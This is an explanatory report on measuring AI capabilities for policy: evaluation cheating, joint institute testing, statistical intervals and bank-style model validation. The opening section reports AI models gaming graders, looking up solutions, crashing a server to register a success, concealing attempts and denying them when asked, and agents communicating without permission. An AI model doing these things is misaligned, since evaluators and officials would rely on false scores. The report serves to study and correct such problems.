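*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, defines cheating as an AI model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. The paper divides cheating into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where the model satisfies the scoring system without doing the intended task. Either kind makes the score misleading, whether or not the model "knew" it was breaking a rule.

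On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI found AI models looking up published solutions, and models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of transcripts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the rates were 0.1% for solution contamination and 0.2% for grader gaming. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, the rate was 4.8%. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific software flaw but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scoring system recorded a success. All of these rates are lower bounds, since the tool used to search the transcripts may have missed cases.

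A rate of 4.8% would mean about 10 cheated successes in the running example's 200 attempts. Without them, the AI model would have 16 successes, or 8%. But a cheated pass doesn't show that the AI model would have failed without cheating, and some cheating takes hacking skill. An attacker who only wants to bring down a website would be happy to flood it with traffic. The best remedy is to close the loophole and repeat the affected attempts. If there is no time, the analyst should report the score with and without the suspect passes, under a rule set in advance in the specification.

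Attempts at cheating are more common than successes. UK AISI found attempts by all five AI models it examined for this behaviour in cyber tests. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The models did not reliably admit to the attempts when asked, and they often did not mention them in their written reasoning. UK AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its published results. It also says that this review slows its work and may become less effective as AI models improve.

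In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 AI models on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The rates vary too widely for any standard correction to work, and a rate on ordinary tasks may not apply to a cyber test, so an assurer has to read the transcripts of the evaluation in question.

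Agents can also cheat together. In August 2026, METR reported that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had communicated without permission and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

### Joint tests between institutes

Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water can check one another by testing samples from the same batch. A laboratory whose figure is far from the rest has reason to examine its equipment. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of joint exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. A larger group tested AI models in several languages and on cyber tasks in February 2025, and the Network published an exercise on agents in July 2025.

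Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that automated scores in the language part of the second exercise looked fairly comparable across languages, with some outliers. But people who knew the languages found errors in the automated results. Similar scores are weak evidence that results are correct if they all come from the same kind of grader, because it may make similar errors in each language.

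The third exercise had one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cyber-attacks. For the first strand, Seah and colleagues describe 158 tasks, mostly adapted from public benchmarks, in English and eight other languages. Two AI models acted as agents and two others as graders. Singapore ran the main tests, while other members translated tasks, marked transcripts and analysed the results for their languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. This was more like several people marking one laboratory's work than a comparison between laboratories. The cyber strand was closer to a comparison between laboratories because three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

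The exercises are more useful for understanding why results diverge than for measuring how far. Seah and colleagues say their main concern was understanding problems of method, not scores. Some public benchmarks used a language model to simulate the agent's tools, so the same command could return different outputs on different runs. The organisers replaced these simulations with hand-written tools. For the cyber strand, they separately analysed prompt variations and virtual machine bugs. The best figure for divergence is still Reuel and colleagues' finding that different organisations' scores disagreed noticeably in about half the cases.

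A full comparison trial would give several institutes the same version of an AI model, the same 40 tasks and the same specification, and let each choose its own elicitation method. The spread of their scores would show how much a score depends on the tester. No such trial seems to be planned. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no published joint exercise after the third, and the United States did not take part in that one.

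### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Much of this checking needs material that a developer or government may have good reason to keep secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues would handle this by sorting safety claims in research papers into three tiers, according to who can examine the evidence:

- Public: anyone can obtain the prompts, code, scoring rules, data (or a harmless substitute) and version details, and rerun the test. This is the default, and it supports a claim at full strength.
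- Controlled: publication would create a material risk, but a confidential panel or approved auditors can examine everything. The public gets a summary, the reasons for any redactions and a statement of what the reviewers covered. The evidence supports a strong but qualified claim.
- Restricted: even confidential review isn't feasible. The authors explain why and weaken the claim to fit. They may mention the result as context, but not use it to argue that an AI model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

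The controlled tier resembles third-party attestation under STREAM, but it also limits what the authors may conclude. In the running example, the institute would probably keep its 40 tasks confidential but show them to the outside assurer. If the institute refused to let the assurer see them, the department could tell its minister that an internal test had produced a rate of 13%, but not that the AI model was below the threshold.

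Confidential reviewers may leak secrets or go easy on companies they know. Vishwarupe and colleagues would admit only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI institutes, for fixed three-year terms, and would exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. These rules help, but they further shrink a small pool of reviewers. The proposed pilot would cover at most five papers per conference cycle. If a claim came from a national institute, some reviewers might also be close colleagues of the people they were judging.

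Developers could also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that refusing even confidential review is informative in itself. This is a weak answer for policy purposes, since developers usually publish these results in their own model reports. A department has more leverage than a conference because it can apply the rule to its own briefings, whatever the developer publishes.

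Another objection is that a reproducible test may still be a poor guide to how an AI model behaves in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and rely on the scope statement to make the gap visible.

The rule also has a drawback that matters more to governments than to conferences, because it weakens claims of danger as well as claims of safety. An institute that found a serious new capability, but could not show anyone the evidence, would have to soften its warning just when a minister might need to act. The department could reasonably take a temporary precaution then, provided that it stated plainly in its advice that nobody outside the institute had checked the finding.

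A neutral host can also keep a test secret while running it independently. In July, NIST (2026) launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers volunteer their AI models, and NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Because the data stay hidden, developers can't train on them. The programme started with results from one AI model on three tests. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, these concern quantum dots, genomics and video, so none is a dangerous-capability evaluation. NIST intends to make the system secure enough for controlled but unclassified information, which might suit some cyber tasks but would exclude classified tests.

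## Calculating and reporting uncertainty

The department's rule concerns the AI model's true success rate, which is the rate the institute would find if it could test the model on an unlimited number of tasks of this kind. Reading the transcripts may satisfy an assurer that the model in the running example succeeded in 26 of its 200 attempts, but 40 tasks can only narrow the true rate down to a range. The release depends on the top of that range.

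### A simple interval

If an AI model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it would probably score a little higher or lower on another 100 questions of the same kind, even if its ability stayed the same. A 95% confidence interval accounts for this variation. If an analyst calculated one for each of many evaluations, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate of correct answers, as long as the method's assumptions held.

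The textbook method starts from the standard error, which is roughly how far an observed rate tends to fall from the true one. For a simple percentage, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. For 83 out of 100, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points, and extending 1.96 standard errors either way gives an interval of 76% to 90%. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 83%, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate rather than from the observed rate. This gives 74% to 89%. The two methods nearly agree here, but they diverge when samples are small or rates are close to 0% or 100%.

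### Comparing two AI models

If a second AI model gets 87 out of 100 on a similar test, its Wilson interval is 79% to 92%. The second model scored 4 points higher than the first, but the interval for that difference is about −6 to +14 points. Based on these scores, the second model could be much better than the first or somewhat worse.

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. To have 80% power to detect a gap between 83% and 87%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each AI model has to answer about 1,250 questions, calculated as (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.83 × 0.17 + 0.87 × 0.13) ÷ 0.04². Few dangerous-capability evaluations have close to that many tasks. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates how many items an evaluator needs to detect a given gap.

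Giving both AI models the same questions makes the estimate of the gap much more precise, because a hard question tends to lower both scores and so has little effect on the gap. If the two models disagree on only 10 of 100 shared questions, with the second model right on 7 and the first on 3, the interval for the gap narrows to about −2 to +10 percentage points, and the number of questions needed for 80% power falls to about 480. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended this paired comparison wherever two AI models have taken the same test.

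Evaluators can detect smaller gaps by also averaging several answers to each question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a 164-question programming test. The smallest gap that an unpaired comparison with one answer per question could detect was about 12 points. Pairing or averaging alone reduced this to about 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

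Unless evaluators average scores over several runs, the same AI model can seem to improve from one day to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes an AI model's answers repeatable, did not remove the variation.

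However, pairing can't help in the running example. The department has to compare one AI model with a fixed threshold of 20%, so it has no second set of scores to cancel out the difficulty of the tasks.

### The running example: 200 attempts at 40 tasks

If the 200 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 2.4 points and the interval would be 8.3% to 17.7%. The upper end would be below 20%, so the department could allow general release.

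But attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Suppose the AI model solved two tasks in all five attempts, one task four times, two tasks three times, one task twice and four tasks once, and never solved the other 30. After it has failed a task four times, a fifth failure adds little information. The 200 attempts therefore contain much less information than one attempt at each of 200 different tasks would.

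Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-task correlation. It is 0 if attempts at one task are no more alike than attempts at different tasks, and 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way. For the pattern above it is about 0.6. The correlation inflates the variance by a factor called the design effect, which is 1 + (attempts per task − 1) × correlation. Here that is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 200 attempts therefore give about as much information as 59 independent ones (200 ÷ 3.4), and the standard error is multiplied by the square root of 3.4, rising from 2.4 to 4.4 points.

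The interval is now 4.4% to 21.6%, so the result fails the release condition. Under its specification, the department has to limit the AI model to vetted customers until the developer adds safeguards. The result would also fail with a one-sided 95% bound, which is 20.2%. That bound could be argued for on the grounds that only the upper end matters here, but using it would double the accepted risk of wrongful release from 2.5% to 5%.

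An analyst can get the same answer without calculating the design effect by averaging the five attempts at each task and calculating the standard error from the 40 averages. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) set out this approach in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and simulated a test of 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating all 400 attempts as independent gave 2.5. Miller had found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large.

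The test was too small to show that the AI model's true rate is below 20%, so the failed condition does not show that the rate is above 20%. With this correlation, the AI model would have passed only with 23 successes or fewer, so how the analyst treats a few suspected cases of cheating could decide the outcome. The commissioner's estimate of the risk of wrongful restriction also needs revising. For an AI model with a true rate of 10%, that risk rises from about 3% to between a third and a half, depending on the method.

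More attempts at the same tasks would barely help. Even with 1,000 attempts at each of the 40 tasks and the same overall rate, the upper end would fall only to 21.1%, because the institute would still have sampled only 40 tasks. For an 80% chance of clearing an AI model whose true rate is 13%, the second round of testing would need roughly 135 to 160 tasks with five attempts at each. The institute builds its tasks by hand, so this would take a lot of work, and the commissioner should see this estimate before signing the specification.

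### These tasks or tasks like them

The clustered interval is right only because the department asked about "tasks of this kind". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well an AI model does on the test's fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the items that could have been in the test, most of which nobody has written.

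If the department cared only about these 40 tasks, their difficulty would not be a source of uncertainty, since the institute tested all of them. The only doubt would be whether the AI model had been lucky in its five attempts at each. The same 26 successes therefore support quite different intervals:

| What the analyst estimates | 95% interval | Release condition |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on these 40 tasks | 10.1% to 15.9% | Met |
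| Success rate if all attempts were independent | 8.3% to 17.7% | Met |
| Success rate on tasks of this kind | 4.4% to 21.6% | Not met |

The middle row answers neither question, because it is too wide for the fixed set of tasks and too narrow for the wider population. An analyst under pressure to find a pass could report the top row without making an arithmetical error, and only a reader who checked it against the specification would notice the substitution. This is a good reason to state in the specification which quantity the threshold applies to.

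Keller and colleagues also recommend a more ambitious method, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). In the simplest form, the analyst assumes that each AI model has an ability, that each question has a difficulty, and that the gap between them determines the chance of a correct answer. The analyst also assumes that the difficulties follow some distribution, usually a bell curve, and then estimates everything together from the full table of results. A GLMM is an analytical model in the AQuA Book's sense, so these assumptions belong in the assumptions log.

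Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual). The GLMMs gave much the same scores as simple averages but narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of AI models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A significantly higher score on a benchmark therefore may not show that an AI model is better at the subject.

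The method can also reveal faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, a question's estimated difficulty for the AI models was only weakly related to the difficulty its writer had assigned. The writers' labels may be wrong, or people and AI models may find different things hard. In either case, tasks that evaluators choose as "hard" by human judgement may not be hard for an AI model.

It is less clear how much a GLMM would help with the running example. Keller and colleagues estimated the difficulty of each question from the results of 22 AI models, whereas the institute has one AI model and 40 confidential tasks. The institute could improve its difficulty estimates by running older AI models on the same tasks. Even then, the calculation treats the tasks as a random sample, but the institute chose them to cover certain stages of an attack. Milletarì and Kundu warn that deliberately selected or related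 tasks may need a different analysis, and that no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### When the AI model never succeeds

When a model succeeds in 0 of 20 attempts, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the evaluators had proved that success was impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use this result as one of their arguments against the formula in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*.

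A better approach is to find the highest true success rate that could plausibly have produced no successes in 20 attempts. If the true rate is r, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is 13.9%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound. An AI model that succeeds in one attempt out of eight on average would still have about a 7% chance of failing all 20. Bringing the upper bound below 5% takes 59 straight failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

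These figures assume independent attempts. Suppose the 20 attempts were five at each of four tasks. With no successes, the data can't show how correlated attempts at the same task are, so the analyst has to use a correlation from similar tests or assume the worst case. If attempts at a task always ended the same way, the evidence would amount to four failures, and the upper bound would be 53%. A report that an AI model "never succeeded" should therefore give the number of different tasks as well as the number of attempts.

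### Attackers who can try again

A low success rate per attempt may offer little reassurance if an attacker can retry without penalty. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The correlation that widened the interval lowers this chance. For example, if the AI model always succeeds against one target in 20 and never against the rest, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen target still have only a 5% chance of producing any success.

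Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% within five attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, it would have solved about 88% within five attempts. Under those assumptions, it would also almost never have solved a task in all five attempts, but it did so for 15.5% of tasks.

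In the running example, the AI model solved 10 of the 40 tasks (25%) at least once, but only 13% of its attempts succeeded. If the department is wrong to assume that defenders would notice a failed attempt, 25% is the more relevant figure, though it covers only five attempts per task. The analyst should report both rates. Extrapolating from 5 attempts to 100 would require another assumption about the 30 tasks the AI model never solved, because the data can't show whether its chance of solving each one was zero or just small.

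### The debate on small samples

Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, recommended textbook standard errors in 2024, adjusted for grouped questions. Bowyer and colleagues replied that these rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees good results only for large samples, while evaluations of advanced capabilities often have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. They recommend the Wilson method for a single score, or Bayesian methods, which start from a stated range of plausible rates and update it with the data.

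Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about Wilson intervals for single scores but disagrees about comparisons. In Arawjo's simulations of paired pass-or-fail results, a simple adjusted formula did better in the worst cases than their Bayesian method and ran much faster. Arawjo also strongly advises against bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the observed results to see how much the score moves) with fewer than 100 items, because the resulting intervals were nearly always too narrow.

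There is less advice for a test like the running example, with a few dozen tasks and several attempts at each. Arawjo's software handles repeated runs, but Arawjo has left validating those methods to later work. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that the textbook method gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, even after adjusting for grouping. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian one designed for grouped data reached the right coverage.

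The choice of formula matters less here than allowing for repeated attempts at the same tasks. For 200 independent attempts, switching from the textbook formula to Wilson raises the upper end of the interval from 17.7% to 18.4%. Allowing for repeated attempts with the textbook formula raises it to 21.6%, and doing both gives an interval of 6.6% to 23.9%. An assurer with limited time should therefore check that the analyst counted tasks correctly before checking the formula. The analyst's design still has to name the method before the test, because the choice would have decided the release if one method had put the upper end at 19.5% and another at 20.5%.

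### How METR and UK AISI show uncertainty

METR summarises an AI model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. The 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top was about 11 times the bottom. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by March the measured horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model could complete nearly all the tasks in the test, which left too few hard ones to show the limit of its ability.

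Most of this width comes from the choice of tasks. METR (2026) noted in March that it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that task choice alone often moves a result by a factor of two in either direction. Two AI models tested on the same tasks share much of this error, so overlapping intervals do not show that the models are equally capable. An official who wants to know whether one model is more capable should ask for an interval for the difference between their results.

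METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), added this uncertainty, and the intervals widened by 14%. A systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. A department could therefore rely more on METR's trend than on its figure for any one AI model.

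The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Fithian suggests reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots that show such irregularities. In METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI models' abilities are becoming harder to measure, and include a section on robustness checks and an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

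UK AISI also gives ranges for some of its headline findings, such as how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI explained why one interval was wider than the others. Such explanations are more useful to an official than the width alone, because they point to what would reduce the uncertainty. The official should also ask whether a range covers only chance variation or also the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

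### What the interval leaves out

An interval covers only the sources of variation included in its calculation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, varied the prompt wording, the temperature and the AI models used for grading. Standard errors calculated in the usual way were 57% too small on a general-knowledge benchmark and 43% too small on a safety test. On the safety test, the largest source of variation was disagreement between AI graders over particular items.

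Adding more items makes this problem worse, because the interval shrinks around a score that still depends on one set of prompts and one grader. The running example avoids disagreement between AI graders because a script marks the tasks, but it uses only one set of prompts. The institute could repeat part of the test with several rewordings of the prompts and include the resulting variation in its interval.

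Other doubts are difficult or impossible to express as a percentage. The UK government's guidance for these is the Uncertainty Toolkit for Analysts in Government, which the Government Actuary's Department developed with eight other departments and a public sector organisation. It covers how to agree on the use of uncertainty in answering the question, and how to identify, measure and present that uncertainty. The toolkit sits alongside the AQuA Book, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *What we found*.

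The advice in the Uncertainty Toolkit for Analysts in Government's *Presenting and communicating uncertainty* depends on how much of the uncertainty the analyst has managed to quantify. If the answer is nearly all of it, the range should be the main message. If large uncertainties remain outside the range, the analyst should not present the range as the final result, because it would look more precise than it is. If little is quantified, it may be better to give no figures at all. The running example belongs in the middle group:

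| Source of uncertainty | In the 4.4% to 21.6% interval? | What to tell the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the institute happened to use, and luck in each attempt | Yes | The range, and that it comes from 40 tasks |
| Elicitation | No | Attackers with better tools or larger budgets could succeed more often. |
| Validity | No | The tasks leave out deception, and success on them may not carry over to a defended network. |
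| Future misuse | No | The test does not show how many people would try an attack or how much harm they would do. |

Elicitation deserves the most prominent caveat because weak elicitation can only make an AI model look less capable than it is. An interval doesn't convey this, since readers take it to mean that the truth could lie on either side of 13%. A long list of caveats at the back of a report is easy to ignore. The toolkit recommends putting the two or three most important ones first and explaining what each means for the decision.

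The toolkit also discourages analysts from using 95% intervals out of habit, since the right level depends on how much risk the decision-maker wants to accept. This is sensible when the commissioner and analyst agree the level in advance, but choosing it after seeing the results is another way to move the threshold. In the running example, an 80% interval would end at 18.6%, so the AI model would pass.

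### Words for probability and confidence

Officials often prefer words to numbers, but people interpret terms such as "unlikely" or "low risk" very differently. The toolkit therefore recommends attaching a number to such terms unless the audience already knows an established scale. British intelligence analysts use the probability yardstick, on which "remote chance" means up to about 5%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. American intelligence analysts use a different scale, on which "unlikely" covers 20–45%, so analysts writing a joint British and American assessment have to state which one they use.

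A confidence interval doesn't translate directly into these words, because it describes how often a method captures the true value over many uses, not the probability that this AI model's true rate is 20% or more. The analyst needs a Bayesian calculation to get that probability. If all success rates were equally plausible before the test, and the 200 attempts count as 59 independent ones, the probability that the true rate is 20% or more is about 10%.

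On the yardstick, the AI model is therefore "highly unlikely" to exceed the threshold. It still fails the release condition because the department chose to accept only a very small risk of wrongful release. A minister who hears "highly unlikely" without the rule might reasonably wonder why officials are recommending a restriction, so the advice has to include both.

Intelligence analysts also state their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind it. This is separate from probability. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a forecast that an attack is highly likely. For the running example, the assessment might read:

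- It is highly unlikely (about a 10% chance) that the AI model's success rate on tasks of this kind, with this computing budget, is 20% or more. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because it rests on 40 tasks from one institute.
- We have low confidence that the result holds for attackers with much larger budgets, because we have not tested this.

The ratings are judgements, and another analyst might choose differently. Giving the reason for each rating lets readers challenge it. Analysts can also use the confidence scale to record doubts about elicitation and validity that they would otherwise omit or express as an invented percentage.

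### A sentence for a minister

Often only one sentence of the analysis will reach the minister. The toolkit warns that figures tend to lose their caveats as they pass between readers, until only the central number is left. The range and its consequence should therefore be in the same sentence as the 13%.

| Bad version | Better version |
|---|---|
| "Testing shows that the AI model succeeds in only 13% of cyber-attacks, safely below the 20% danger level." | "The AI model succeeded in 13% of attempts at our test tasks, but with only 40 tasks the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 22%, so it has not met our condition for general release, and attackers with more computing power might succeed more often." |

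The arithmetic in the bad version is correct, but "cyber-attacks" presents a result from 40 test tasks as a claim about the real world. "Safely below" compares the observed rate with the 20% threshold, but the department's rule applies that threshold to the upper end of the interval. A minister who relied on this version would approve a release that the department's rule forbids. The better version is longer and less pleasant to read, but an official who shortens it to "the AI model has not met our condition for general release" will still convey the right decision.

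## Independent validation, borrowed from bank model risk management

A minister who reads that an AI model's true success rate is "anywhere from about 4% to 22%" has to trust the analysis behind the range. Bank executives are often in the same position when they approve trades and loans using estimates they could not recalculate themselves. Their safeguard is independent validation, which resembles the work of the AQuA Book's assurer. The assurer mostly acts before anyone relies on a result, but bank validators also monitor the analytical model for as long as it is in use and compare its estimates with what later happened.

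### Model risk and effective challenge

Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on wrong or misused analytical models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing this risk. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter.

Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify an analytical model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. In the invented cyber evaluation, an assurer who hopes for more work from the developer has poor incentives, one who has never run an agent test lacks competence, and one whose objections the department can ignore in week five has no influence.

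SR 11-7 divided independent validation into three kinds of check:

- Conceptual soundness: whether the design, assumptions and data suit the purpose. For an evaluation, this covers much of what the AQuA Book calls validation.
- Ongoing monitoring: whether the analytical model still works as conditions change. The 20% threshold in the cyber evaluation rests on a judgement about the free tools attackers already have, so someone has to notice when those tools improve.
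- Outcomes analysis: whether the estimates match what actually happened. "Backtesting" is the best-known form.

The OCC (2011) also expected banks to keep an inventory of their analytical models. It warned that model risk "can be diminished but not eliminated", and advised banks to limit how they use the models and to supplement the results with other information.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The losses came from the bank's Chief Investment Office, where rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale for the size of his positions. The office measured its risk with "value at risk" (VaR), an amount that its daily losses should exceed only rarely. In January the office was over its VaR limit, and at the end of that month it adopted a new model that cut the figure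 by about half.

JPMorgan's own task force described what had gone wrong in a January 2013 report. The employee who built the new analytical model had never built one for VaR before. The model ran on a chain of spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank's review group approved the model after requiring only limited backtesting and paying too little attention to the results. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

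Osterrieder writes more bluntly, in the lecture notes *Model Risk Governance*, that traders changed the analytical model to reduce the reported risk. The task force's findings also fit a more ordinary explanation, that people under pressure did not closely examine a result they wanted.

SR 11-7 had been in place for nine months by then, and JPMorgan had a group that reviewed analytical models, so the case doesn't show that guidance prevents losses. Three checks would probably have caught the error: a second person rebuilding the spreadsheet calculation, a reviewer asking why measured risk had halved overnight, and a proper backtest.

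### Counting exceptions: the Basel backtest

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced a backtest in 1996 for banks that use value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate capital. Each day the bank estimates a loss that its actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors count how many times the actual loss was larger, called "exceptions", over 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

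The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone. The table shows how likely each zone is for an accurate analytical model and for one with an estimate that losses exceed twice as often as they should. These probabilities assume that exceptions on different days are independent. The last column gives the 1996 multiplier, by which the bank had to multiply its VaR to find its required capital.

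| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if accurate (1% of days) | Chance if too optimistic (2% of days) | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 3 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 4 |

An accurate analytical model almost never lands in the red zone, so supervisors can presume that a red result means something is wrong. But even with a full year of data, the test often fails to detect a moderate error. The over-optimistic model lands in the green zone 44% of the time. A yellow result is ambiguous, so the penalty rises gradually within that zone.

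Large errors are much easier to detect. If a bank's VaR is half what it should be, and its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the estimate on about 12% of days. That makes about 31 exceptions a year, far into the red zone. The first ten would take about four months to appear, but a reviewer doesn't have to wait for them, because the bank can run a new analytical model on last year's data before approving it.

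### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with shorter guidance, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banking organisations with over $30 billion in assets. The previous threshold was $1 billion, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two texts, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The full text of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, contains no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

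SR 26-2 keeps the three kinds of check but describes them in much less detail. Orrick notes that it drops the long passages on VaR backtesting and on verifying computer code. Effective challenge now requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. Incentives are no longer part of the definition, although SR 26-2 still mentions conflicts of interest between the people who build analytical models and those who check them. SR 11-7 discussed separate reporting lines and pay in detail, whereas under SR 26-2 the quality of independent validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

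The regulators loosened the rules partly because industry feedback suggested that banks, especially small ones, were following them more rigidly than intended. Anyone who copies the rules could run into the same problem. But the change doesn't show that separating the people who build a model from those who check it was useless. A department borrowing the practice for AI evaluations would do better to keep incentives in its definition of independence, because the firms that might check a developer's work often depend on developers for access or income.

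SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to govern these systems under their general risk management. In the OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request had not appeared by mid-June, according to the security vendor DefenseStorm (2026), and there was still no sign of it in early December. Meanwhile, regulators were privately questioning banks about how they use AI, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

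On 4 November the OCC (2026) published a framework, also non-binding, to help its examiners assess banks' use of generative and agentic AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for such systems, with the scope, frequency and independence of checks adapted to how fast the system changes and how much its answers vary.

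Britain has kept firmer expectations for a narrower group of firms. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies only to firms with permission to use their own analytical models to calculate regulatory capital. FIN's *BoE publishes policy statement on model risk management principles for banks* lists its five principles as identifying analytical models and classifying their risk; governance; development and use; independent validation; and measures to mitigate model risk. Britain therefore treats independent validation as a separate principle, while US banks have more freedom to decide how independent their validators should be.

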